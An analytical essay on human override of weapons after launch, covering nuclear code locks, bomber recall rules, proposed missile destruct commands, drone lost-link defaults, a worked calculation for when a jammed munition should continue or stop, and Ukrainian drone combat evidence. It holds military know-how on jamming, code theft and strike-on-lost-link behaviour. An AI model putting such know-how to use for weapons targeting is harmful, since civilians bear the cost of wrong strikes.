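An operator can call off some Spike missiles in mid-flight, but an American president can't do the same with an intercontinental nuclear missile, even though it takes about half an hour to reach Russia. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* calls this a deliberate choice (Allen and Levin, 2024). Officials feared that an enemy could use radio signals to disable the missiles in flight. They accepted elaborate locks on nuclear weapons before launch, so they did not object to outside control as such.

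### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, states the basic requirement that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

Almost any device that prevents an unwanted detonation can also fail and prevent a wanted one, so meeting one half of the rule makes the other harder to meet. The department requires that, before a warhead receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's life in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. It sets no such limit for deliberate misuse, whose probability would be hard to calculate.

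Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, has its own methods for estimating how reliably crews would receive and carry out a valid order. The results are classified, and the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* warns that the methods may overstate how well the system would work in wartime.

### A lock that needs a code

In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an air base in West Germany where German fighter-bombers were carrying American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American soldier on guard what he would do if the German pilots took off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure. Agnew told him to "shoot at those things [the bombs] and don't worry about it", as Burr recounts in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014).

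President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to put locks on them, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put the cost at $23.4 million and the completion date at August 1964.

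Wiesner listed four aims for such a lock, from easiest to hardest. It could stop a psychotic individual, satisfy the legal requirement for US control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authorization during a crisis or battle, or make the weapon useless to anybody who seized it. He thought the available hardware would probably stop an individual and would deter troops. To meet the last aim in full, the weapon would need anti-tamper protection that preserved command authority by destroying the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock.

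The device, which became known as a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. The first ones were electromechanical locks that took a preset number, and some bombs had a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Later versions accept codes of up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. There are a trillion 12-digit codes, so if a lock allowed ten attempts, a thief guessing at random would have a one in 100 billion chance of finding the right one.

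Some weapons also have an active protection system, which automatically damages critical components when it senses unauthorised access. Others have a command disablement system, which lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion.

Before launch, code locks protect a nuclear weapon and keep it under command. The weapon stays inert without the code, which neither a thief nor a disobedient crew has. An enemy can't set it off by jamming the radio either.

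A lock could undermine the "always" half of the rule, since a crew that never receives the code cannot fire its weapon. Wiesner answered that headquarters could send the code wherever it could send an order to fire. If communications were bad enough to block the code, they would probably block the order too. In a crisis, headquarters could also release the code in advance to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore both the old readiness and the old risk.

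Senior officers resisted anyway. *When your security is too secure*, a message on a cryptography mailing list, attributes much of their resistance to politics. Generals who distrusted Kennedy took the order as a sign that he distrusted them, although the original worry was about host countries and about enemy troops overrunning bases.

Missiles on American soil got locks much later. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on Minuteman, the main land-based missile, until a feasibility study was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that the missile had no locking codes until 1977, and said that for decades nuclear command had leaned "much more strongly toward always". Blair also wrote that the launch code was 00000000, but Bellovin (2004) objected in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair's account confused permissive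 action links with a different set of controls. Today, missile crews on land and in submarines need a code from outside to launch.

### Bombers that turned back

Bombers let the Air Force react to a warning without committing to war. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a system called "positive control" for them, according to the National Security Archive. Crews would take off on an alert and fly toward their targets, but each had to turn for home at a set point on its route unless it had received the "go" word.

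According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a crew that received the order still had to confirm it with its base, check the message and frequency in case the order was an enemy decoy, and get a further order to proceed.

The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reports that the "go" word reached 95 percent of the aircraft in tests. At that rate, about five bombers in every hundred would have gone home by mistake in a real war. If the crews had instead been ordered to attack unless told otherwise, about five in every hundred would have bombed the Soviet Union after a false alarm with the same radios.

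Once a crew had the "go" word, the default reversed, and the crew would attack unless a recall reached it. Time reported that commanders could still call the aircraft back until it dropped its bombs.

The Air Force's chief of staff saw the problem with missiles at once, writing that the United States would not want to fire them on a doubtful warning because they "could not be turned back" if the alarm proved false. A long-range missile burns its engines for about five minutes and then coasts, so it can't fly back.

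A designer could copy part of the bombers' rule by keeping the warhead inert until a second code arrived in flight. But the enemy could then keep the warhead from arming by jamming that code. A bomber that missed its "go" word would return to base within a few hours, ready to fly again, whereas the missile would be lost. Alternatively, the designer could have the missile continue by default and fit it with a receiver for a destruct command.

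| Control | If no message arrives | What the target country could gain by jamming | What it could gain from a stolen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock before launch | The weapon stays locked | It might prevent an authorised launch | The use of any weapon it had also seized |
| Bomber waiting for the "go" word | The crew goes home | It could send the attack home | Nothing, since the code would only bring on the attack |
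| Bomber after the "go" word | The crew attacks | Nothing, since it wants the recall to arrive | It could send the attack home |
| Missile with a destruct receiver | The missile continues | Nothing, since it wants the command to arrive | It could destroy an authorised attack |
| Missile without one | The missile continues | Nothing | Nothing |

Jamming is a minor issue for a nuclear destruct command because the target country would want the signal to reach the missile. The new danger is that the target country might send the signal itself.

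### The case for a destruct command

Test missiles carry command destruct equipment for range safety, so the basic hardware exists. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), by the physicist Sherman Frankel, makes the fullest public case for putting this equipment on operational missiles.

Frankel began with a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised that, after an accidental or unauthorised launch, it would "immediately make every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. But the United States had no means of doing so, and Frankel could not find any official study of the question.

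In Frankel's scheme, sensors would detect every launch, and a control centre would check whether it was authorised. If it wasn't, the centre would send a destruct code through a satellite and tell the target country what was happening. He calculated that a satellite in geostationary orbit would need no more than 12 watts to reach the missile, about as much as a household LED bulb uses. This assumed 50 different 32-bit codes, each repeated six times over ten minutes.

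The hard part was convincing the target country that the warhead was no longer a threat. Quietly disarming it would be cheapest, but the target country would still see it coming and might retaliate before it landed. A conventional explosion would be more visible, but a hostile government could fake one while the warhead continued toward its target. Frankel therefore also considered detonating the warhead at very low nuclear yield, far out in space, where the target country's satellites could detect the X-rays.

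Later advocates worried about different dangers. Sam Nunn, a former senator, proposed destruct devices for American, Russian and other missiles, in case a renegade colonel or a terrorist launched one. Nunn argued that they would work better than a missile defence system and cost less, according to Cole (2001). Allen and Levin worry about a launch that a government orders by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that a satellite report of an American attack was false. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flares. Allen and Levin argue that if the Soviet Union had retaliated, its leaders would have discovered the error within minutes and been unable to do anything about it.

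A destruct command is much better suited to stopping a single missile launched by a renegade colonel than a mass launch caused by a false alarm. Suppose the United States launched all of its roughly 400 land-based missiles by mistake, and the destruct command worked on each with a probability of 0.999, the reliability that the federal rule for rocket launches requires of the ground transmitter. If failures were independent, the chance of the command failing on at least one missile would be about one in three, compared with one in a thousand for a single stray missile.

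Defenders of the present system reply that safeguards should work before launch. According to an article from the Arms Control Association, the Air Force requires nuclear software to make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. That protects well against a renegade colonel, but does nothing against a president who gives a valid order because of a false warning. US nuclear controls concentrate on preventing use without the president's authorisation, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

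### Who else might have the code?

General Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command, made the classic objection to recalling missiles. Allen and Levin quote his warning that any way to recall or destroy a missile in flight would give "knowledge agents" a chance to "dud" it, or make it useless. His command refused to put destruct charges on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to set them all off in flight.

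If Power was worried that an enemy could guess the code, Frankel had a good reply. A 32-bit code has more than four billion possible values, and the missile could accept only a limited number of attempts during a short period. An enemy with 100 attempts would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing correctly. Allen and Levin add that modern encryption and noise-resistant radio have made a secure one-way link to the missile much more practical than it was in Power's day.

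But Power referred to "knowledge agents", and a spy who has the code doesn't need to guess it. Somebody has to generate the codes, store them and be able to reach them within minutes. Frankel proposed keeping them in separate groups, so that no single theft would expose the whole force. He also suggested splitting each code among several centres. If any three of five centres could together reconstruct a code, a thief would have to penetrate three of them, but losing three in an attack would leave too few to reconstruct it.

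Allen and Levin would program the codes just before launch, which leaves a spy less time to steal them. This works well for an authorised launch, but in an unauthorised one, the people programming the codes might be the ones headquarters wants to stop, unless the design gives them no control over that step.

By Blair's account, the launch codes had a weakness that would have let two members of a Minuteman crew compose a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force. This is a reason to have some way to stop a missile after launch, but also to doubt anyone who says that a new set of codes has no such weakness.

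Frankel consulted McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, who said that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". To address this, Frankel proposed a second code, the "disable code". The destruct receiver would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided on war, headquarters could send the disable code, which would switch the receiver off permanently and make any stolen destruct code useless.

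This answer is ingenious because it keeps the override when a mistaken launch is most likely and gives it up when an enemy would most want to exploit it. But if the president launched because of a warning, Frankel would leave the receiver on to allow about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was true. If it was, an enemy with stolen codes could use them during that time.

Deterrence also depends on what people believe about the codes. A government that wrongly thought it had stolen them might risk an attack, and a president who suspected a theft might doubt his own missiles. Cryptographic proofs can't settle such doubts, because they can't rule out an undiscovered spy. Frankel thought a destruct system could strengthen deterrence in one respect, because an enemy would more readily believe that a president would launch on warning if he could change his mind afterward. Frankel acknowledged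 that a president might then "play chicken" with missiles in the air, but considered this objection unrealistic.

The retired submarine commanders he spoke to disliked the idea of a destruct command, mainly because it would make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links even more, and in 1990 the thousands of nuclear weapons on US naval vessels still had none. If forced to choose, the commanders leaned toward a destruct command, which would at least not prevent them from firing.

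Frankel concluded that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical basis for rejecting a destruct command on national security grounds. This goes too far, because so much depends on the people who hold the codes. But separate codes and a disable code would make it very hard to "dud" the whole force, which was Power's main fear. The case for a destruct command seems stronger than the case against it when a single missile is launched without authorisation. It is much weaker for a mass launch on a false warning, and a president who counted on the command might launch sooner.

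### What carries over to conventional weapons

Power's objection loses most of its force when the weapon is a loitering munition. If an army launches 1,000 munitions at $50,000 each and the enemy stops 1 percent of them with forged aborts, the army has lost ten munitions and half a million dollars. It does not need its enemy to believe that every munition will arrive. (A small country that relied on a huge stock of drones to deter an invasion might be an exception, particularly if they all shared a key.)

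Operators of autonomous weapons also need to abort attacks much more often than nuclear forces would. A nuclear missile's target, such as a city or a missile silo, will still be there when the missile arrives half an hour after launch, so nuclear planners want a destruct command only for a launch that should never have happened. The operator of an autonomous weapon may need to abort a proper attack because the target truck has moved or a bus has stopped beside it.

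Conventional munitions are also easier to stop. Frankel noted that even nuclear cruise missiles, which can steer and take hours to reach their targets, would need far less redesign than ballistic missiles. On command, a cruise missile could disarm its warhead and turn toward the open ocean. A loitering munition can do something similar if there is empty ground within reach, and nobody has to convince a rival government that it has turned away. The munition can also follow the bombers' rule and attack only after a positive order, but a jammer could then prevent the attack by blocking that order.

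Keeping the codes secure is harder for conventional forces than for nuclear ones. The Department of Defense screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons and requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to one. An army can't do this for a munition that a soldier carries in a tube, and it should expect the enemy to capture some of its equipment. If several headquarters each held part of the abort code, they would be far too slow to combine the parts during a ten-second dive. Giving each munition its own key is a more realistic protection.

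Allen and Levin's confidence in the radio link doesn't apply to loitering munitions either. A nuclear missile spends most of its flight in space, and its target doesn't want to block a destruct command. A loitering munition may be diving straight at a jammer. The enemy there would also like the attack to stop, but jamming the link to break the operator's control also blocks the abort command.

Frankel's disable code could be useful in a cheaper weapon. A commander sending a munition against an isolated radar, in an area where the enemy might have stolen some keys, could switch off its abort receiver for that flight, but would leave it on over a town. Someone who knew the target would then decide whether to give up the override, instead of a designer deciding years earlier for every munition of the type.

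## What should a weapon do when it cannot hear its operator?

If a commander switches off a munition's abort receiver or an enemy jams it, the munition can only follow its default behaviour. Its electronics usually can't identify why radio contact was lost. The cause may be a hill, a power failure at the ground station, the death of the station's crew or jamming, and one default may have to serve in every case.

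### Six defaults

The main options for the loitering munition in the earlier examples are:

| Default | What an enemy gains by jamming | Main danger to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | No protection for the target, though the operator can no longer abort | The strike goes ahead after a bus has pulled up |
| Hold in a waiting area | Time to move the target or shoot the munition down | The battery runs out, and the munition needs another default |
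| Return to base | The target survives, and the flight home may give away the launch site | An armed munition arrives among friendly troops |
| Land | The target survives, and the enemy may capture an intact munition | The warhead may still be live |
| Disarm and crash | The target survives, and the enemy may find a wreck to study | The munition can fall on someone |
| Self-destruct in the air | The target survives | Fragments fall on whoever is below |

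The enemy can save the target truck by jamming, at least for a while, under every default except continuing the attack. Landing puts the weapon's secrets at the greatest risk and relies most on its anti-tamper protection.

Many published procedures are for unarmed aircraft, and they often combine several defaults. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) describes a drone that hovers if it briefly loses an outside service. If it permanently loses communications but can still navigate, it returns to base. If it has also lost track of its position, it makes an emergency landing, and if it can't do that safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. This order is sensible for a civilian drone, whose owner loses little when it abandons its errand, but every one of these steps would delay or end a munition's attack.

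The US Air Force's *ACCMAN11-2RQ-4V3* (2026), the operating manual for the unarmed RQ-4 Global Hawk, covers where the aircraft should crash if it can't reach a suitable airfield without undue risk to people and property. Planners load "termination points" in unpopulated areas and "ditch points" at sea, away from shipping lanes and oil rigs. If a point is in another country's territory, that country has to approve it. Anyone approving a mission plan must consider how a predictable flight path can minimise first loss of life, then damage to equipment and property.

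Civil regulators want predictability too. *UAS Lost Link*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls for a lost-link procedure to include at least a route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures and termination points. Air traffic controllers must have access to this information. A later FAA study suggested telling controllers about a lost link within two minutes and keeping the aircraft from turning for at least four minutes after controllers receive its route.

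In war, an enemy who knew an aircraft's lost-link route could jam the aircraft and wait for it along that route. Crews of the armed MQ-9 Reaper therefore revise the route in flight. The US Air Force's *AFMAN11-2MQ-9V3* (2023) calls this route the "emergency mission" and requires pilots to update it for threats, weather, terrain and restricted airspace. Crews check its status at least once an hour, and at low altitude they must keep it continuously up to date.

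An out-of-date default can be dangerous. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) reports that, in online discussions, the most common cause of runaway drones was the "return to home" setting. Impatient owners took off before the drone had saved its new home position, so it headed for an earlier one, which could be several states away. An army that moves its launch sites every few hours could easily make the same mistake.

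A drone that loses contact with its operator may not return even if its emergency route is correct. In 2017 a crew lost all contact with an MQ-1B Predator, an older armed drone, about 16 hours into its mission. Neither radar controllers nor a fighter aircraft detected it with certainty near its emergency route. The US Air Force accident report lists its location as unknown, so nobody could recover or destroy any secrets it carried.

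### Veto and permission

The choice of default is easier to analyse if we divide weapons into veto designs, which proceed unless someone tells them to stop, and permission designs, which stop unless someone tells them to proceed.

While the link works, an operator who sees the bus in time can prevent the strike with either design. If the link is jammed, a weapon with the veto design still attacks, while one with the permission design aborts. Someone who can forge commands can stop a valid attack by a veto weapon with a false "stop", or use a false "proceed" to make a permission weapon carry out an attack that its own side never approved.

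The Reaper uses a permission design for its missiles. Under the manual, the crew must positively identify a target before releasing a weapon, and must keep two switches, the master arm and the trigger, off until they intend to fire. If the link fails before then, the crew has no way to fire.

The supervised gun on a warship is a veto design, meaning it fires unless a sailor stops it. A permission design, which would wait for the sailor's approval, would work badly here because missiles arrive within seconds and the sailor would rarely choose not to shoot one down.

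Permission designs have an advantage under jamming because the operator can stop them by going silent, whereas a jammer can drown out a stop command. Reaper crews use the same principle to control the aircraft's flight. A Department of Defense accident report describes a crew that lost the signal from their aircraft on its final approach because another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power. About a minute later, following emergency procedures, they cut their own signal to the aircraft so that it would fall back on its programmed behaviour.

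This works only if the crew knows whether the aircraft is receiving commands. A US Air Force report on another accident found that a Predator's crew believed the aircraft had lost the link in both directions and was flying its emergency mission. In fact, the aircraft had regained the command link, and the control station sending it commands had its throttle at idle.

Directive 3000.09 combines the two approaches. An autonomous weapon may proceed without further input inside its limits of time and area, but the Department of Defense applies a permission rule once it can't keep within them. (The lost-communications clause in the 2012 version was a permission rule too, but only for choosing new targets.)

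At least one recent scoring system for human control does not distinguish veto designs from permission designs in its measure of override. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) gives a weapon 0 for override if it has no abort path, 0.5 if the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Applied to munitions, this scale would give 0.5 to both a veto design and a permission design with the same jammable radio, although under jamming the veto design would strike and the permission design would not.

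### When is it worth continuing?

A simple calculation can help in choosing between continuing and stopping. The numbers are illustrative.

Let q be the chance that the operator would have called off the strike if the link had worked. Let V be the value of a valid strike, and H the net harm of a wrong one. Stopping scores zero. Continuing gains V with probability 1 − q and loses H with probability q, so its average score is

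(1 − q)V − qH

Continuing is therefore better than stopping when

q / (1 − q) < V / H

If a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a valid one does good, then V = 1 and H = 20, and the odds limit is 1 to 20. The munition should therefore stop if q, the chance that the operator would have wanted to abort, is higher than 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

However, stopping doesn't always score zero. If the munition can return and attack the same truck the next day, and half the value of the strike remains, the limit falls to 2.4 percent. If the munition can't be recovered and might fall on somebody, an expected harm of 0.2 from stopping would raise the limit to 5.7 percent. Other things being equal, a reusable drone should therefore stop sooner than an expendable one.

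### An enemy who adapts

So far the calculation treats jamming as bad luck. But an enemy who learns that jamming saves its trucks will do more of it.

Suppose the enemy jams 90 percent of attacks by munitions that stop when they lose contact, but only 30 percent of attacks by munitions that continue. Suppose also that the operator makes the right decision whenever the link works. A stopping munition then succeeds only in the 10 percent of attacks without jamming, for an average score of 0.1(1 − q)V. A continuing munition makes every valid strike, but it also makes the wrong ones that jamming keeps the operator from aborting, so its average score is (1 − q)V − 0.3qH. Continuing is better when

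q / (1 − q) < (0.9 / 0.3) × (V / H)

The odds limit triples to 3 in 20, and q may reach 13 percent. The table shows the results of 100 attacks with V = 1 and H = 20.

| Chance the operator would have aborted (q) | Stopping: valid strikes | Stopping: score | Continuing: valid strikes | Continuing: wrong strikes | Continuing: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 96 | 1.2 | 72 |
| 8% | 9.2 | 9.2 | 92 | 2.4 | 44 |
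| 13% | 8.7 | 8.7 | 87 | 3.9 | 9 |
| 20% | 8 | 8 | 80 | 6 | −40 |

The table also supports the military case against a stopping default, which is that it gives the enemy a cheap defence. At q = 4 percent, an army whose munitions stopped would have to launch 1,000 of them to make the 96 valid strikes that 100 continuing munitions would make. At $50,000 each, that is $50 million instead of $5 million if none are recovered. An army short of munitions would also leave many targets standing, and more of its own soldiers would be killed or wounded as a result.

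Ukraine increasingly uses partly autonomous drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut the link to their operators, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), which cites an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment.

But the higher limit depends entirely on the ratio of 90 to 30. An enemy that faces a dozen types of drone may jam everything that flies. In that case, the default of one type doesn't affect the jamming, and the limit goes back to 4.8 percent. Using a jammer is also risky, even if it is cheap to buy, because it has to transmit and other weapons can home in on the signal.

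The two limits also apply to different decisions. A designer choosing a default for the whole stock may influence how much the enemy jams. A commander setting the default for one flight has almost no influence on jamming, and so should use the 4.8 percent limit. When q is 8 percent, each commander has reason to choose a stopping default, but if they all do, the enemy jams more and the average score drops from 44 to about 9. Governments face a similar conflict over ransoms, since refusing to pay may discourage future kidnappings but is very bad for the current hostage.

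### Deciding in advance

The chance that the operator would want to abort grows with the time since the last contact, because trucks leave, buses arrive and ceasefires begin. Suppose that in each minute of silence there is about a 1 percent chance of something happening that would make the operator call off the strike. After t minutes,

q = 1 − e^(−0.01t)

This reaches 4.8 percent after 4.9 minutes and 13 percent after 14 minutes. If these numbers are right, a munition should continue for the first few minutes of silence and then stop.

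A time limit of this kind is an override given in advance. If the operator can't get an abort through in the sixth minute, whoever set a five-minute limit has already ordered the munition to stop. Jamming can't block that order, just as it can't block the rules in a rocket's autonomous flight safety system.

Area limits complement time limits because the right time limit depends heavily on where the munition is. Over empty sea, where the risk might be 0.1 percent a minute, the two time limits allow 49 and 140 minutes. In a busy town with a risk of 5 percent a minute, they allow about one minute and just under three. An area limit can also reduce H by keeping the munition away from a hospital or a border, where a wrong strike would be especially harmful.

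Scharre (2023) notes that Directive 3000.09 allows for constraints beyond time and area. One could be a limit on how long a weapon can go without contact from its operator, although the directive does not require it.

Commercial drones already have such limits. Under Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), an X10 drone that loses contact during an automated task continues the task until a timer runs out, then starts the return that the operator configured before the flight. If a pilot was flying it by hand, it hovers until the timer runs out. The operator can set the timer's length.

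A very short limit on lost contact suits civilian flights better than attacks. In the design example in *DesCert* (2022), a drone treats three seconds without a signal from its ground station as a lost link. It goes to a rally point, tries for five seconds to restore the connection, and then returns to its launch site. After three such losses, it stops trying to restore the link and ends the mission. In a munition, settings like these would let the enemy stop an attack with a few seconds of interference.

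Short limits also cause false alarms. The Global Hawk manual lets a commander authorise a second active data link for some takeoffs, because a dead spot on the airfield could otherwise make the aircraft abort its takeoff automatically.

With a longer limit, the enemy has to jam for longer. A munition flying at 30 metres per second covers nearly 9 km in 4.9 minutes and about 25 km in 14 minutes. To make the limit expire before the munition arrives, the enemy would have to start jamming it that far from the truck and continue throughout its approach. A small jammer on the truck could not do this, but it could still jam a munition until the limit expired if the munition had arrived early and was circling within range.

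The operator can extend the limit by sending a short "still valid" message. On the slow link described earlier, a 0.64-second gap in the jamming every few minutes would be enough to keep the munition going. Each message gives permission for a limited time, and it should reset the clock only if the operator has fresh information about the target, since a message from someone who can't see the road does not reduce q.

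The operator should also be able to interrupt the default action once the link returns. In *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (2017), the pilot can retake control of a drone that is returning to base. If it is already landing, the pilot can resume normal flight only if the motion sensors, propulsion, radio link and battery are all in good enough condition. An army might also require a new order before a munition that has aborted an attack can start another, in case the target has changed.

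Testing whether a weapon keeps to its limits without a link to its operator requires cutting that link. In a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, a small drone chose an armoured engineering vehicle from several objects and dropped explosives on it. According to the headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), the drone relied on a human-drawn map. But InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that the link stayed up throughout and that a pilot was on standby but never had to step in. The demonstration is evidence that the drone could attack within limits people had set, but not that it would stop at the right time without a link.

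Some researchers think that decisions made before launch should count for more in debates about human control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful human control", which it defines as direct oversight and intervention by an operator, with "meaningful human command". It argues that it is paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet requirements for human control. This argument seems fair for the minutes when a limit is still a good guide to what the commander would want. It is less convincing when the limits are loose enough to let the munition fly over a town for an hour.

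### How far to trust the numbers

H and q are guesses, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The table keeps the earlier risk of 1 percent per minute and varies only the harm of a wrong strike.

| Harm of a wrong strike (V = 1) | Highest q if jamming is fixed | Minutes of silence | Highest q if the enemy adapts | Minutes of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 18 | 38% | 47 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 4.9 | 13% | 14 |
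| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 2.9% | 3.0 |

Two officers who agreed on all the facts but valued civilian lives differently could therefore set limits of one minute and 18 minutes. Estimating q is no easier. An army could count from its records how often operators called off attacks when the link was working, but attacks under jamming may be different. For instance, the enemy is likely to use jamming to protect its most valuable equipment, so jamming is weak evidence that the target is real.

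A single value of H also combines mistakes of very different severity. The munition may only make a hole in the road if the truck has driven away, but it could kill dozens of people if a bus has parked in its place. Suppose nine in ten aborts would be for an empty road, with a harm of 1, and one in ten for civilians, with a harm of 100. The average harm is then 10.9 and the limit is 8.4 percent, but nearly all of the harm comes from the rarer mistake. A camera that could recognise an empty road would make the munition more efficient but do little to protect the people on the bus.

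Many munitions may also go wrong together. If 100 lose contact and each has an independent 4 percent chance of making a wrong strike, the army should expect about four wrong strikes. But if the reason to abort would be a ceasefire, there is a 4 percent chance that all 100 strikes are wrong. The average is the same, but 100 strikes after a ceasefire could restart the war, so each would do more harm than it would alone. If that doubled H to 40, the limit would fall to 2.4 percent. Armies should therefore set shorter time limits for large salvos than for single munitions, particularly during ceasefire talks.

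The deepest objection is that unlawful harm to civilians should not be weighed against military value at all, because no amount of military value can justify it. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to adopt prohibitions on autonomous weapons as well as regulations, and a developer can't avoid a prohibition by claiming a higher V. Even *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, which scores weapons numerically, treats the legal duty to distinguish civilian from military targets as a limit. Its framework identifies the point at which autonomous operations against civilian infrastructure can't comply with the law, but does not establish that operations short of that point do comply.

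Given this objection, a commander should first rule out any default that would make the launch unlawful, and use the calculation only to choose among the rest. The objection can't require zero risk, because an operator with a perfect link also makes mistakes, and the law on proportionality already involves some weighing.

On that approach, the 13 percent limit is much harder to defend than the 4.8 percent one. When q is 8 percent, continuing under jamming does more harm than good in the attack at hand, and the policy has a net benefit only because the enemy jams fewer attacks overall. Less jamming in other attacks hardly seems to be the kind of "concrete and direct" military advantage that counts under the law.

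## What have combat, tests and accidents shown?

The war in Ukraine has produced plenty of evidence about how often drones hit their targets, but very little about how often anyone stops one. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports that Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced 819,737 successful drone strikes for 2025, all confirmed by video. This is one side's count of its own successes, and it leaves out drones that jamming brought down and attacks that an operator called off.

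### Hit rates

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The usual remedy for jamming is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and a small onboard computer steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that using onboard navigation for terminal guidance raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. These figures are based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, rather than on a count of launches.

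The gain depends heavily on the skill of the human pilots it is measured against. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. Using the midpoints of those ranges, a rate of 75 percent would be six times the typical rate but less than twice a skilled pilot's. Even that gain may be overstated, because Ukrainian technicians who work with autonomous weapons told The New York Times (*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*, 2025) that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

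Users have reported results from a few small samples. The TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, hit its target on all of its first ten launches in one unit's trials, but a pilot in another brigade said only about half of its first 20 combat strikes succeeded (Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing Le Monde). Ten hits out of ten is consistent with a true success rate above about 69 percent, and ten out of 20 with a rate from 27 to 73 percent. These ranges barely overlap, so the second brigade probably faced harder conditions. The company claims two to four times as many successful hits for about 10 percent more money, but Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data.

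None of these rates measures losses to jamming. CSIS lists three other reasons why FPV missions fail: the drones are hard to fly, hills and the horizon block the radio, and targets move. Terminal guidance helps with all three, so a higher hit rate is not a measure of how many drones enemy jammers had been stopping. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said that friendly jamming also frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones.

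Hit rates are also poor evidence about human override, and may discourage operators from using it. An operator who turns a drone away from a bus lowers the unit's success rate unless somebody records why.

A person still flies most drones all the way to the target. In March 2026, KSE Institute (2026), the research arm of a Kyiv university, described AI in Ukrainian drones as still mainly "human-in-the-loop". But the number of drones that can finish an attack alone is growing quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. By the end of 2025 one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules to frontline units.

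### Calling off an attack after lock-on

With at least some systems, operators can call off an attack after the drone has locked on to a target, if the link is working. The best public evidence is a demonstration of NORDA's Underdog module that a New York Times reporter watched in western Ukraine.

A test pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car less than a mile away and lifted his hands from the controller. The drone dived by itself until it almost reached the windshield. The pilot then switched back to manual control and banked away. He repeated this from a greater height, again taking over at the last moment.

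This shows that a late abort is possible, but the test was easy. It took place in daylight, against a lone car at low speed, with no power lines or branches in the way, and the account mentions no jamming. Two successes are also too few to establish reliability, since an abort that worked only 22 percent of the time would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 20. The US standard for the ground system that destroys stray rockets is a reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. To show that the abort meets that standard, the pilot would have to turn the drone away about 3,000 times without a failure.

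The opposite happened in combat near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. Jammers had stopped two manually flown drones from reaching a warehouse where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. A Ukrainian crew then sent a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance supplied by a venture of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The crew locked it on to the building and released it. The drone lost its connection on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall.

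This was a military success because the guidance did what the pilot of the first two drones could not. But once the signal dropped, the crew could not have stopped the attack if a civilian had walked out of the warehouse.

Other makers describe the same behaviour when the link fails. DroneXL (2026) reports that a drone with The Fourth Law's guidance completes its strike even after losing all communication, though a human still finds the target and commits the drone to the attack. According to Just Security, the Ukrainian drones that struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 could also adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal. Losing the link triggers a module from the manufacturer TAF Drones, and the company promised in an announcement quoted by Kyiv Post that the drone would then strike alone, without the operator.

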